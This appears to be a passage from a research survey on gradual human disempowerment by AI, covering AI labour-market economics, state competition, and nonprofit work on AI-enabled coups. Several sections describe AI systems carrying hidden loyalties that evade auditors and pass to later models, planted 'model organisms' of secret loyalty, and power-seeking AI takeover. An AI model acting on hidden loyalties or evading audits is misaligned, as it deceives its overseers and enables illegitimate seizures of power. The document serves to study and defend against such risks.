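Other teams are building similar models, mainly for historical research. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller one and published a set of 2,344 events for testing what such a model knows and whether it contains information from after its cutoff. The second test is especially important for Duvenaud's project. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, found that models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answer, but could not match commercial models when they had to write answers. That is discouraging for forecasting, since a useful forecast usually has to be written out and explained.

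Even a leak-free model with a good record for 1930 to 2026 would have been tested only on a world whose institutions still needed people.

Duvenaud's second project, mentioned in the interview with Wiblin, is a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would define how much agency people are losing and track it over time. No version seems to be public. The 2025 paper contains two obvious candidate measures, workers' share of US GDP (around 60% for over a century) and consumer spending's share (fairly stable at around 70%). Neither would settle the argument with Tom Davidson, because wages can fall while the money goes to other humans. An index would need some measure of who makes decisions, which is much harder to find in national accounts. Data on single conversations, such as those in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude users, could help but would cover only individuals.

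### Kasirzadeh and Barez

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University as of August 2025, studies how AI risks accumulate. Her publications since the accumulative-risk paper include the legal article with Hacker and Edwards, which applies the same concern to EU law but does not test the hypothesis. Researchers could test it by checking, for example, whether countries that have already suffered many small digital harms recover more slowly from a shock such as a large cyberattack.

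Fazl Barez of Oxford works on how to resist authoritarian governments that use AI. In his Vancouver talk, he asked whether a given capability helps states or citizens more, a narrower question that may be easier to answer. For example, a model that helps a ministry read everyone's messages can also help a small newspaper read the ministry's budget. Knowing which use gains more from each improvement would help engineers decide what to build. This report classifies the work as adjacent to gradual disempowerment because the threat it addresses is a government that wants control.

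### Would people really let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a critic of this work, is in the same city as Kulveit, at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences. A Czech education ministry program paid for his research. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August, Jedlička (2026) took the 2025 paper and Kasirzadeh's as the leading examples of gradual scenarios and argued that both lack a working account of society. In his view, their feedback loops only make matters worse, and people lose their jobs and influence without ever organizing effectively to keep them.

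He thinks real societies would push back. People act on their expectations, as when depositors cause a bank to fail because they expect it to. Threatened workers fight, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals who may organize better. Countries also differ, so the European Union's labor protections or the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could lead to different outcomes. People may grow attached to AI companions or rebel against them, and he imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" forming hostile political blocs. His "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI causes enough upheaval to redirect its development, possibly before such AI exists.

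The complaint about one-way feedback applies well to some of the newer work. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulated governments that keep spending on visible crises and lose the experts who could prevent the next one. The decline in people's capacity to govern becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with standard safeguards, though these figures come from equations about institutions that do not exist yet. Sahoo recommends remedies, such as protected budgets and deliberately slow decisions, that would provide the kind of negative feedback Jedlička wants, but nothing in the simulated society produces them.

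The complaint is less fair to the 2025 paper. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and unions, and argue that these lose their force once an employer can hire machines. They also describe a social mechanism in corporate lobbying and persuasion, whether or not it is strong enough. Another works through expectations: firms and students stop investing in skills that they think AI will replace, which hastens the replacement.

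The Luddites are also a poor counterexample. Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived, and their economy still depended on human labor, whereas the disputed claim is about an economy that doesn't.

His better point is that today's workers still have leverage and can use it before machines can do their work. The loss of leverage explains only why a later strike would fail. To explain why early resistance would fail too, Kulveit and his co-authors have to point to lobbying and persuasion by companies, but companies sometimes lose ordinary political contests like these.

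Duvenaud had partly answered the critique a year earlier, in the interview with Wiblin, where he predicted plenty of conflict. He argued that if 30 or 40% of people had no work and could protest all day, the state would collapse unless it cracked down, and it would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. In this version, people lose their freedom because they resist. Jedlička himself accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, so showing that people will resist doesn't show that they will succeed.

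"Smooth" is the wrong word for Kasirzadeh's scenario, which includes partial recoveries and ends in riots and wars. But the rioters are a symptom of the collapse and are not trying to prevent it, so the criticism is right on that point. It applies more to this one paper than to her work as a whole. Jedlička notes that Kasirzadeh has also studied, with Gilardi and others, how stories about AI shape the debate over its risks.

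The critique is strongest against the claim that disempowerment would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanence. People must have lost their influence, and they must have no realistic means of ever recovering it. The second condition is very demanding because every later election, uprising and reform would have to fail in every country, including those that adopted AI slowly or under different rules.

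Kulveit and his co-authors would answer that competition eliminates the holdouts. This is probably the main point of disagreement, and Morgan MacInnes's Vancouver talk on competition between states addressed it. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Liam Patell replied that with only two states, there is a stable outcome in which both maintain their citizens' welfare. The world has many more than two states, but perhaps only two lead in AI, so whether Patell's result applies depends heavily on which number the model should use.

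Jedlička does not offer a rival forecast. He says his mechanisms aren't yet a procedure for building scenarios, and that gradual disempowerment might proceed for a long time before a revolt interrupts it. His account is therefore compatible with almost any outcome. A historian or sociologist could make it testable by studying under what conditions resistance to a new technology has changed how a country adopted it, and how often those conditions hold for AI today.

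### Who is on the list, and who is missing

The dates below are those of the latest affiliation on record, and some of these people may have moved since.

| Name | Institution | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | Charles University, Prague (2025) | How do systems of many people and AIs behave? | Theory from physics, ecology and machine learning |
| Raymond Douglas | Telic Research (January 2025) | How could people lose influence without an AI takeover? | Argument, workshops |
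| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto (spring 2026) | Can AI forecast social change, and how much influence have people lost? | Models trained on old text; a planned index |
| David Krueger | University of Montreal and Mila (January 2025) | How could AGI be paused? | Argument |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Carnegie Mellon University (August 2025) | Can many smaller harms add up to a collapse? | Philosophy, scenarios, legal analysis |
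| Fazl Barez | University of Oxford (July 2025) | Which AI capabilities help states, and which help citizens? | Comparison of capabilities |
| Tianyi Alex Qiu and Zhonghao He | Peking University and University of Cambridge (June 2025) | Do chatbots and users lock in shared beliefs? | Mathematical model, simulation, chat logs |
| Subramanyam Sahoo | Cambridge AI Safety Hub (March 2026) | Does short-term politics remove people from government? | Simulation |
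| Petr Jedlička | Czech Academy of Sciences (August 2026) | How would societies resist or redirect AI? | Social theory, historical cases |

The universities and academies in the table are in Czechia, Canada, the United States, Britain and China, and none are in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. The gaps in Africa and the Middle East are especially unfortunate because scholars in Nigeria or the Gulf states have seen firsthand how a government lives on oil revenue. That is one of the closest existing parallels to a government living on taxes from AI profits.

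Most of the people listed are computer scientists or philosophers, and none is a historian or anthropologist. The most sociological contribution comes from the critic, who works at an institute of philosophy. Jedlička would add historians of technology, social psychologists and economists who study institutions. They could help first with the lock-in study, which has a year of data on what people typed but whose team has not yet asked those people what they believe.

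## Which economists and political scientists study a world that needs less human labour?

The argument for gradual disempowerment combines an economic assumption that AI could make most human work much less valuable with a political claim that people whose work nobody needs will lose their influence. Economists have modeled the economic assumption in detail and disagree about it. Far fewer scholars study the political claim, and one of the few direct exchanges about it was a pair of talks at the Vancouver workshop totaling 19 minutes.

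Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia is the economist closest to the field. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, he studied financial crises until 2015, when he turned to AI, and he launched the university's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) in August 2025. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that as of September 2026 he co-directed EconTAI and headed research on transformative AI at Anthropic. That month the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American nonprofit, published *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), which he edited with Ajay Agrawal of Toronto and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford.

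Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson, expect less from AI than Korinek does and write more about power. Most of these economists' work is related to structural risk but not directly about it.

### Ten machines per worker

The field relies most on the model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They break work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's face, and rank the tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In the model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises as technology improves. The tasks are complements, so more of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another, much as a restaurant without a cook gains little from hiring more waiters.

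In one of their examples, the economy has ten machines for each worker, and a machine does an automated task exactly as well as a person. K is the number of machines per worker, and Φ is the share of tasks machines can do. If tasks are strong complements (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2), output per worker is [Φ⁵/K⁴ + (1 − Φ)⁵]^(−1/4), and the wage is output per worker to the fifth power times (1 − Φ)⁵. Both formulas hold until Φ reaches K/(K + 1). The table shows the results with ten machines per worker and then with twenty, with the wage before any automation set to 1.

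| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 82% | 10 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 91% or more | 10 | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 90% | 20 | 16.4 | 12 | 73% |
| All | 20 | 21 | 1 | 5% |

Automation helps workers at first. As machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which pay more because they limit output. Once machines can do more than about 82% of tasks, too many workers compete for those that remain. At 91%, some have to take work that a machine could do, and every worker then earns only what a machine would cost for the same work. Wages fall by about 85% between the third and fourth rows, even though output rises by a third.

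If this is roughly right, we can predict little from rising wages, because wages rise fastest shortly before they collapse. They also collapse before machines can do everything.

Investment in machines can keep labour scarce for longer. With twenty machines per worker, people stay scarce until machines can do 95% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, which they simulated under several scenarios. If machines become able to do all tasks within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse, while growth settles at 18% a year. If this takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines can't do. Wages also collapse in this case, but start to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

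### What if some work stays human?

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether people keep a tenth of the tasks. If they do, they earn twelve times the original wage and receive most of the income. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, because a society might want humans in these roles however good machines get.

They also simulated a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages keep rising, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. A shortage of something nobody can manufacture, such as minerals, undoes the benefit of a long tail of human tasks. In a simulation where such a resource earns a tenth of income, labor stops being scarce after about 25 years, even though some tasks always remain for people.

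Pascual Restrepo of Yale is much less hopeful about the work that would remain for people. In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the same volume, Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary. Restrepo suspects that academic economics is supplementary too. Once AI can do any job given enough computing power, every bottleneck is worth automating, so only supplementary work is left exclusively to people. Their pay has a ceiling, because an employer would switch to AI if a person cost more than the computing power needed to replace them.

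Suppose an economy has 100 workers, AI can replace each of them with one unit of computing power, and each worker or unit of computing power produces one unit of output. With 100 units of computing power, output is 200 and the workers receive half. With 900 units they receive 10%, and with 9,900 they receive 1%. Their wages stay the same throughout, so they receive none of the growth.

The two models treat judges differently. For Korinek and Suh, the economy can't do without a task that society reserves for people, so the task's price soars. Restrepo instead classes judicial work as supplementary. In an economy a hundred times larger than today's, companies might pay almost anything for a hearing before a human judge, as Korinek and Suh's model implies, or write contracts that send disputes elsewhere, as Restrepo's implies. Restrepo's answer seems more plausible for commercial disputes, and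 Korinek and Suh's for criminal trials, where the state can forbid alternatives to a human judge. Either way, a high wage for judges depends on keeping a law that reserves the work for people.

Restrepo's result describes the long run, which may be some way off. He uses the human brain, at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, as a rough guide to the computing power needed to replace a person. At the lowest figure, replacing eight billion people would take 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second, about 8,000 times the 10²¹ he gives for all the world's computers, based on 2023 estimates. Labor could therefore keep a large share of income for years after AGI arrives. But the brain is a poor guide for work that computers do far more efficiently, such as arithmetic, and nobody knows how many jobs will fall into that category.

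He also proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as in an economy with no computing power at all. Otherwise a group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AI and produce the old way. But wages can meet that condition and still fall sharply. In the table, wages after the collapse are no lower than in the first row, yet workers have lost most of what they earned at the peak. He also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, whereas workers in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo answers that people own land and energy as well, but this helps only the people who do own them, and only as long as courts enforce their titles.

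### How fast, and how much?

Korinek told Cole that, according to his latest result, fully automating AI research could bring "a really significant growth explosion within as little as three years". Restrepo finds no such explosion, even when he assumes that AI does all the science too. Growth speeds up in that case but stays tied to the growth of computing power.

The difference comes from the two economists' assumptions about that growth. Restrepo takes it as given from outside the model, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model extra output is invested in more machines, which produce more output and more research. Companies have been putting enormous sums into data centers, which supports Korinek, though chip factories and power plants take years to build. The explosion would also raise wages, because each worker would still earn only what a machine earns, but research would keep making the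 machine more productive.

Acemoglu expects far smaller productivity gains. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), he estimated that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, and multiplied that share by the average cost saving on each task, about 14%. This gave a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. The method is sound for small changes, but the result can only be as accurate as the 4.6% estimate, which he made before AI agents could complete long tasks on their own.

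Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, offer three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. According to the projections in Brown (2026), *How AI might reshape the economy*, GDP in January 2030 would be 1.6%, 8% or 32% higher than without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The team also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fit the middle scenario.

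Even in the extreme scenario, workers are no poorer on average. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses a calculation from the paper by Korinek's team. Labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is 32% larger, so workers' total income is about the same. Office workers lose income while others gain. Restoring the pay of the cognitive occupations would require a government to redistribute about 9% of GDP, and Korinek's team knows of no precedent for compensation on that scale after a technological change.

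Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, finds this too gloomy. He argues that accountants can retire while young people become nurses, and that shifting taxes from wages to consumption would help workers without new spending. He notes that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and that Britain paid roughly 5% to compensate slaveowners after abolition. Both figures are well below 9%. The British precedent is also awkward because Parliament compensated the owners, who had political influence, and gave the freed people nothing.

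The data from 2026 don't settle the dispute. In September, Korinek said that "you can't really see AI anywhere yet" in the big economic statistics. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. Economists at AI companies have mostly reported the same.

The clearest sign of an effect so far comes from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) by Tsyvinski, another Yale economist. He combined 34.8 million job postings by American public companies with data on about two quadrillion tokens of AI use. He measured each company's exposure by checking whether its share price moved with weekly use of AI agents. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. After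 the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, the six-month gap was 4.7%. The gap was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and use of AI in general had no such effect once he accounted for agents.

Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, although Tsyvinski found that the measure agreed with what companies told investors about their use of AI. Comparing companies also can't show whether jobs lost at one reappeared at another. Still, the pattern fits what Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported from payroll records in August 2025, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. If companies mainly stop hiring beginners, total employment will barely change for years, so the Budget Lab and Tsyvinski could both be right.

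### Income or influence?

Korinek and Restrepo see the main problem as how to distribute the gains. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land and sharing out its returns. Both ideas need a government that wants to do this. He ends his chapter by remarking that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." He means that people may lose their sense of purpose, but he doesn't pursue another implication, that workers would lose the bargaining power they get from being able to strike.

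In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new machines have made most people richer only when workers were strong enough to claim a share and employers used the machines to create new tasks for people. Wages in early industrial England stagnated for decades until unions, the vote and new kinds of work raised them. They conclude that societies can and should steer AI toward helping workers, but by their account this requires workers to be organized.

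Brynjolfsson, a mainstream economist, described this circle in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap". Workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power in the labor market and in politics, which makes it hard for them to change the policies that took that power away. The 2025 disempowerment paper makes a very similar argument. Brynjolfsson's 2025 research agenda with Agrawal and Korinek also covers the concentration of power.

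*Weak, Despotic or Inclusive* (2023), by Acemoglu and Robinson, presents a formal model that could be useful here, although it isn't about AI. In the model, a state and its civil society compete, and each builds up its strength in response to the other. Countries that start out nearly alike can end up with a despotic state (as in China), a weak one (as in much of sub-Saharan Africa) or an inclusive one (as in northern Europe). If AI strengthened governments and weakened unions, even slightly, a country near the dividing line between these outcomes could move toward despotism without any further outside change. Someone would need to estimate how close today's democracies are to that line.

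### When states compete

Tabarrok's taxes and Restrepo's universal income depend on a government being free to be generous. Morgan MacInnes and Allan Dafoe argue that pressure from rivals may prevent this, and MacInnes's Vancouver talk drew parallels with past episodes of technological competition. MacInnes and co-authors had already written about how competition and technology shape the internal structure of states in "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024).

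For example, a state that needed millions of healthy, literate conscripts and factory workers had a military reason to pay for clinics and schools. If drones and automated factories win wars instead, those services become an expense that a less scrupulous rival can avoid. A government that cares about its citizens may still cut their protections because it fears losing to a state that has already done so.

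According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Liam Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue in reply that welfare can survive under conditions such as a contest between only two states. Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies which strategies spread when players copy those that succeed.

A simplified case, which is not Patell's own model, shows why the number of states might matter. Two rival states can watch each other closely. If one cuts pensions to buy drones, the other soon does the same, and both end up with poorer citizens and no advantage. Both know this, so neither makes the cuts. Suppose that in any decade each state has a 5% chance of getting a government that makes them anyway. The truce then has a 90% chance of lasting the decade between two states, but a 36% chance among twenty.

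The two sides therefore differ in how many serious competitors they assume. Some indirect evidence suggests that the number matters. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of the past two hundred years, found that states adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more of them, and attributed this to the fear of attack or coercion. A world with two dominant powers might therefore leave governments more room to be generous than a world with more.

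In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, Levine and Modica modeled societies that compete through conflict and found that a single state tends to become dominant when outsiders have little influence. In their simple example, that state has high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. A truce between two powers would have to prevent both an arms race and the dominance of either power. That might require strong third countries, but competition from those countries also makes a truce harder to keep.

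Among Levine and Modica's papers, *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies* shows most clearly what AI could change. They argue that conflict favors societies with the most "free resources", meaning the output left after paying for subsistence, work incentives, and claims such as transfer payments. Today a state that stopped feeding and paying its workers would have no output to fight with. If machines produced the output, that spending would not help the state in a conflict, and a universal income would put it at a disadvantage against any rival that didn't pay one.

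## Which nonprofits study AI-enabled concentration of power?

A handful of nonprofits study who might use automation to seize power, whereas economists of automation mostly study what people will earn once machines can do their work. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has shaped much of these nonprofits' thinking. GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI also work on many other questions in AI policy, and the remaining groups are very small. Most of this work is adjacent to structural risk because it covers only one mechanism, in which AI replaces people whose cooperation a ruler used to need.

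### Forethought

The philosopher William MacAskill co-founded Forethought. He also founded the Forethought Foundation, a separate organization that closed in 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. Forethought's *About us* page lists 14 staff. Nine are researchers, including MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Not all nine work on concentration of power. Forethought also studies who should control resources in space, what rights AI systems should have and whether people could make deals with them. Its researchers don't have to agree with one another, and its *Careers* page from August 2026 says it has no "house views".

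Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts, or $5.1 million for 16 if donors gave more. At the time, it had enough money to run on the smaller budget until mid-December 2026. It was still hiring in August, so more has presumably come in. Forethought reported in an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund that it had raised $5.2 million in twelve months from private donors and institutions. Two large grantmakers, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, recommend it to donors they advise. Its director, Dalton (2025), explained in *Forethought has room for more funding* that it was nevertheless a poor fit for Good Ventures, Coefficient's main funder. Forethought accepts gifts from employees of AI companies and monitors their share of its income.

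The general case for its research is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, March 2025). An intelligence explosion is the runaway progress that might follow once AI can do AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI systems doing research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force people to make a rapid series of decisions that would be hard to reverse. These decisions concern new weapons, the legal status of digital minds, claims to resources in space and the danger of a takeover by whichever humans control the AI. They disagree with the many people who expect an intelligence explosion and think that everything depends on alignment. On that view, humanity loses control for good if alignment fails, and AI can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds.

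They also argue that people can't always leave these decisions to a future superintelligence, because some will come up before it exists and some opportunities will close early. For instance, a rule about who may command robot soldiers is much easier to pass before the soldiers exist.

The urgency depends on how fast AI advances, since ordinary politics could deal with most of the list given fifty years. The evidence on this is thin. A related Forethought paper examines how many times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research effort. If the answer is more than one, automated research accelerates itself, and if it is less than one, the acceleration fades. A commenter named Serhat pointed out under Forethought's appeal that estimates for computer vision range from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with either result.

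### Three ways to need fewer accomplices

Forethought is best known for *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published in April 2025. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too. Davidson and his co-authors ask what would happen to this protection if AI outperformed the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. They identify three risk factors.

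One risk is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader, which could come about without anyone planning a coup. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces, and so has a legitimate reason to want military systems to follow orders. In a crisis, officials might deploy such systems without deciding what they should do if an order conflicts with the law. A company might also train its AI engineers to obey any legal instruction because stricter ethical limits would slow the work down.

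Another risk is that an AI system could have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to install them, especially once AI does most of the work of building new AI and few employees are left to notice. One generation of systems could pass its hidden loyalties on to the next. Outside auditors might miss them if their own AI was much weaker than the company's.

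The remaining factor is exclusive access. Rising costs may reduce the number of leading developers, and fewer people inside each company may have access as AI replaces researchers. Executives could also demand versions without the usual restrictions. A few people would then have far better advice and far more skilled labor than everyone who might want to stop them, and they could use both to install the other two kinds of loyalty.

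The report gives no probabilities for any of this. Serhat complained about that too, and asked how anyone would test whether the proposed safeguards work. The complaint about probabilities is fair, though there may be no good way to estimate how likely an event is when it requires technology nobody has yet. The argument also depends on several things going wrong together. The two kinds of loyalty are dangerous mainly if governments and armies deploy AI widely, and exclusive access requires a large lead over competitors.

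### The proposed safeguards, and who could remove them

Davidson and his co-authors want rules, ways of enforcing them, and enough independent people with the power to object. They say AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone give an AI a hidden loyalty. No individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should buy AI from several developers so that one compromised supplier can't decide the outcome. Companies can write such rules into their model specs (documents that describe how a model should behave) and into contracts with governments.

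To enforce the rules, companies would let independent auditors examine a model's internals and training data. Different teams would control different stages of development, and someone would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model to reveal later tampering. Security would have to protect against even the company's own chief executive, which is unusual because most security departments report to the chief executive.

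The report's advice on sharing AI depends on what the AI can do. Nearly everyone should have access to tools for strategy and general intellectual work. Hacking tools should go first to the people who defend critical systems. Tools for designing weapons should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee them. Sharing a dangerous tool widely helps terrorists and hostile states, while giving it to one person makes a coup easier, so the report usually favors giving access to a moderately large group of trusted users.

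That partly answers Konwinski (2026), who objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that restrictions in the name of safety let a handful of companies decide who works at the frontier. He takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and wants a public research commons with enough resources to compete. Forethought's researchers could accept most of this, but would probably disagree with him about how soon academics should get the most dangerous models.

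An obvious weakness of the safeguards is that a leader strong enough to stage a coup may be strong enough to cancel them. The report offers several replies. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and powerful people who would lose from a change can resist it. Many would-be autocrats are opportunists who would take an easy chance to seize power but wouldn't spend years creating one. Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have reason to support limits on everyone.

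The point about opportunists seems strongest, because it requires only that safeguards make a coup harder. The last reply gets weaker every year, because a company or president who is clearly ahead no longer has the same reason to agree.

For the same reason, the authors are wary of proposals for a single national AI project. If one project were far ahead, nobody else could reliably check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the army would have only one supplier. They concede that centralization might reduce racing between companies and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models, but they advise against it unless other risks require it.

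### Law-following AI

Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank formerly called the Legal Priorities Project, specialize in the rule that AI should obey the law. A representative paper, "Law-Following AI" (2025) by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. An official can refuse an illegal order partly because a court may punish those who carry it out. Since an AI agent doesn't fear punishment, the paper calls for developers to build the refusal in.

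Deciding who interprets the law is much harder. Suppose a president orders an AI agent to freeze a protest movement's bank accounts and attaches a memo explaining why this is legal, but the agent predicts that a court would eventually disagree. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* lists almost exactly this problem among its open questions. Refusing would mean that a machine overrules an elected official based on a guess, but if the agent complies, the movement may no longer exist by the time the court rules.

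An appendix to Forethought's report on coups considers three ways to decide what an AI's rules mean, and finds a danger in each. If the AI follows what the rule-writers intended, they gain enormous hidden power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it interprets the text itself, somebody may find an unforeseen loophole. The appendix recommends a very large search for difficult cases before anyone deploys such systems, which is sensible but doesn't settle who has the final say on what the rules mean.

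O'Keefe was also the lead author of "The Windfall Clause" (2020), a report GovAI published while it was at Oxford. It proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, for example those above 1% of the world's output. *Here Are The Pathways* (Lamerton, 2026) still lists the clause as one of two popular proposals against the concentration of wealth in a few AI companies. GovAI also works on many other dangers, and belongs to a consortium that models chemical, biological and nuclear risks for the European Commission. GovAI as a whole is therefore relevant to this subject, but some of its individual research, such as Liam Patell's on competition between states, is much more directly relevant.

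### The smallest groups

Alfie Lamerton started Formation Research near the end of a master's degree to work on lock-in, which he defines as some feature of the world, usually a bad one, becoming stable for centuries or longer. He admits the definition is hard to turn into something researchers can measure. His profile at the training program MATS lists his work under "Structural Risk and Societal Dynamics", a label few people in this field use.

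Lock-in proved too broad a topic for Formation Research, a tiny organization. In *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* (2026), Lamerton recalls that Forethought was doing the conceptual work he had planned, "but much better and faster than me". He turned to experiments instead, starting with a six-week pilot. With help from Davidson and the alignment researcher Fabien Roger, he produced what he calls the first model organisms of secret loyalty. A model organism is an AI model to which researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it.

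This also partly answers Serhat. Researchers can plant a loyalty, ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it, and count how often they succeed. A high success rate would still be little evidence that auditors could find a loyalty hidden by a much more capable AI. Lamerton expected to continue this research for another 6 to 12 months, after which Formation Research might audit models for companies or governments. He was still recruiting a founding team when he wrote.

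EuroSafeAI's best contribution so far is probably *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, which one of its members published in 2026. It uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. The author thinks technical people can do least about economic power and more about armies and bureaucracies. The paper's suggestions include using research on how autocrats protect themselves from coups to protect institutions from their rulers, and building AI systems with different allegiances that watch each other.

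The author names Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the main groups and guesses that "perhaps a dozen" people work on the problem full-time. The 80,000 Hours guide estimates a "few dozen", but includes part-time work. Neither estimate is fully independent of Forethought. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, and EuroSafeAI's map recommends that guide along with Forethought's report. One Forethought employee, in *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, worries that the organization is "a bit of an echo chamber". The same could be true of the wider field, so agreement among these groups is weak evidence that they are right.

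### One problem or two?

Davidson has explained AI-enabled coups as a slight variation on the usual story of AI takeover, in which people build superhuman AI that turns out to be power-seeking and seizes power for itself. In his version, as quoted in EuroSafeAI's map, a small group controls the AI, and it seizes power for them.

This helps to explain why his colleagues treat a seizure of power separately from gradual disempowerment. People can try to stop the plotters of a coup beforehand, whereas the remedies for gradual disempowerment look more like tax reform. Lamerton separates the two for the same practical reason, and adds an intermediate category in which wealth and influence slowly become concentrated without anyone using force.

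Gradual disempowerment can make a coup easier, even if it never runs its full course, because institutions stop needing human cooperation. Longview Philanthropy calls this "coalition substitution". A president who wants to cancel an election today needs people to draft the order, close the polling stations and arrest the judge who objects, and any of them can refuse or call a journalist. Suppose that over ten years the government replaces most of these people with software to save money. Nobody has plotted anything, and each step may have been popular, but the next president who wants to cancel an election needs far fewer accomplices.

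The 2025 disempowerment paper's argument implies that even if every coup plotter were caught, competition could still push people out of institutions, and that the winners of a coup might later lose control to their own AI systems. Law-following AI wouldn't help much either, since replacing staff and lobbying for friendlier laws are usually legal. Those who worry about coups reply that ambitious people won't wait for a slow process to finish. 80,000 Hours adds that the first company to automate AI research might gain a lasting lead well before most workers lost their bargaining power.

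In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a possibility that doesn't fit neatly into either account. Elections would continue, and the candidate who offered the best material benefits would win. Voters would be getting rich and wouldn't mind that a small group of oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment and shaped what people believed. That group would be firmly in charge without anything recognizable as a coup having taken place.

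Hadshar doesn't claim to know which danger is larger. In *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces her guide, she wrote that people often work on remedies for only one of them, and that she would like more analysis of how they compare. She suggests that publishing who uses which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, might help against all of them. David Duvenaud and Nora Ammann, who both helped write the disempowerment paper, commented on her work, and Ammann debated it with her on a Forethought podcast, *Checks, balances, and power concentration*.

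### Who checks the government?

Safeguards against AI companies may strengthen governments. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that closer oversight of these companies could make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for a government official. Longview Philanthropy warns applicants that tools for detecting hidden loyalties in AI models could also give a state control over how companies train them. Discussing the danger could also backfire by giving ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or by convincing rivals that they had to seize it first.

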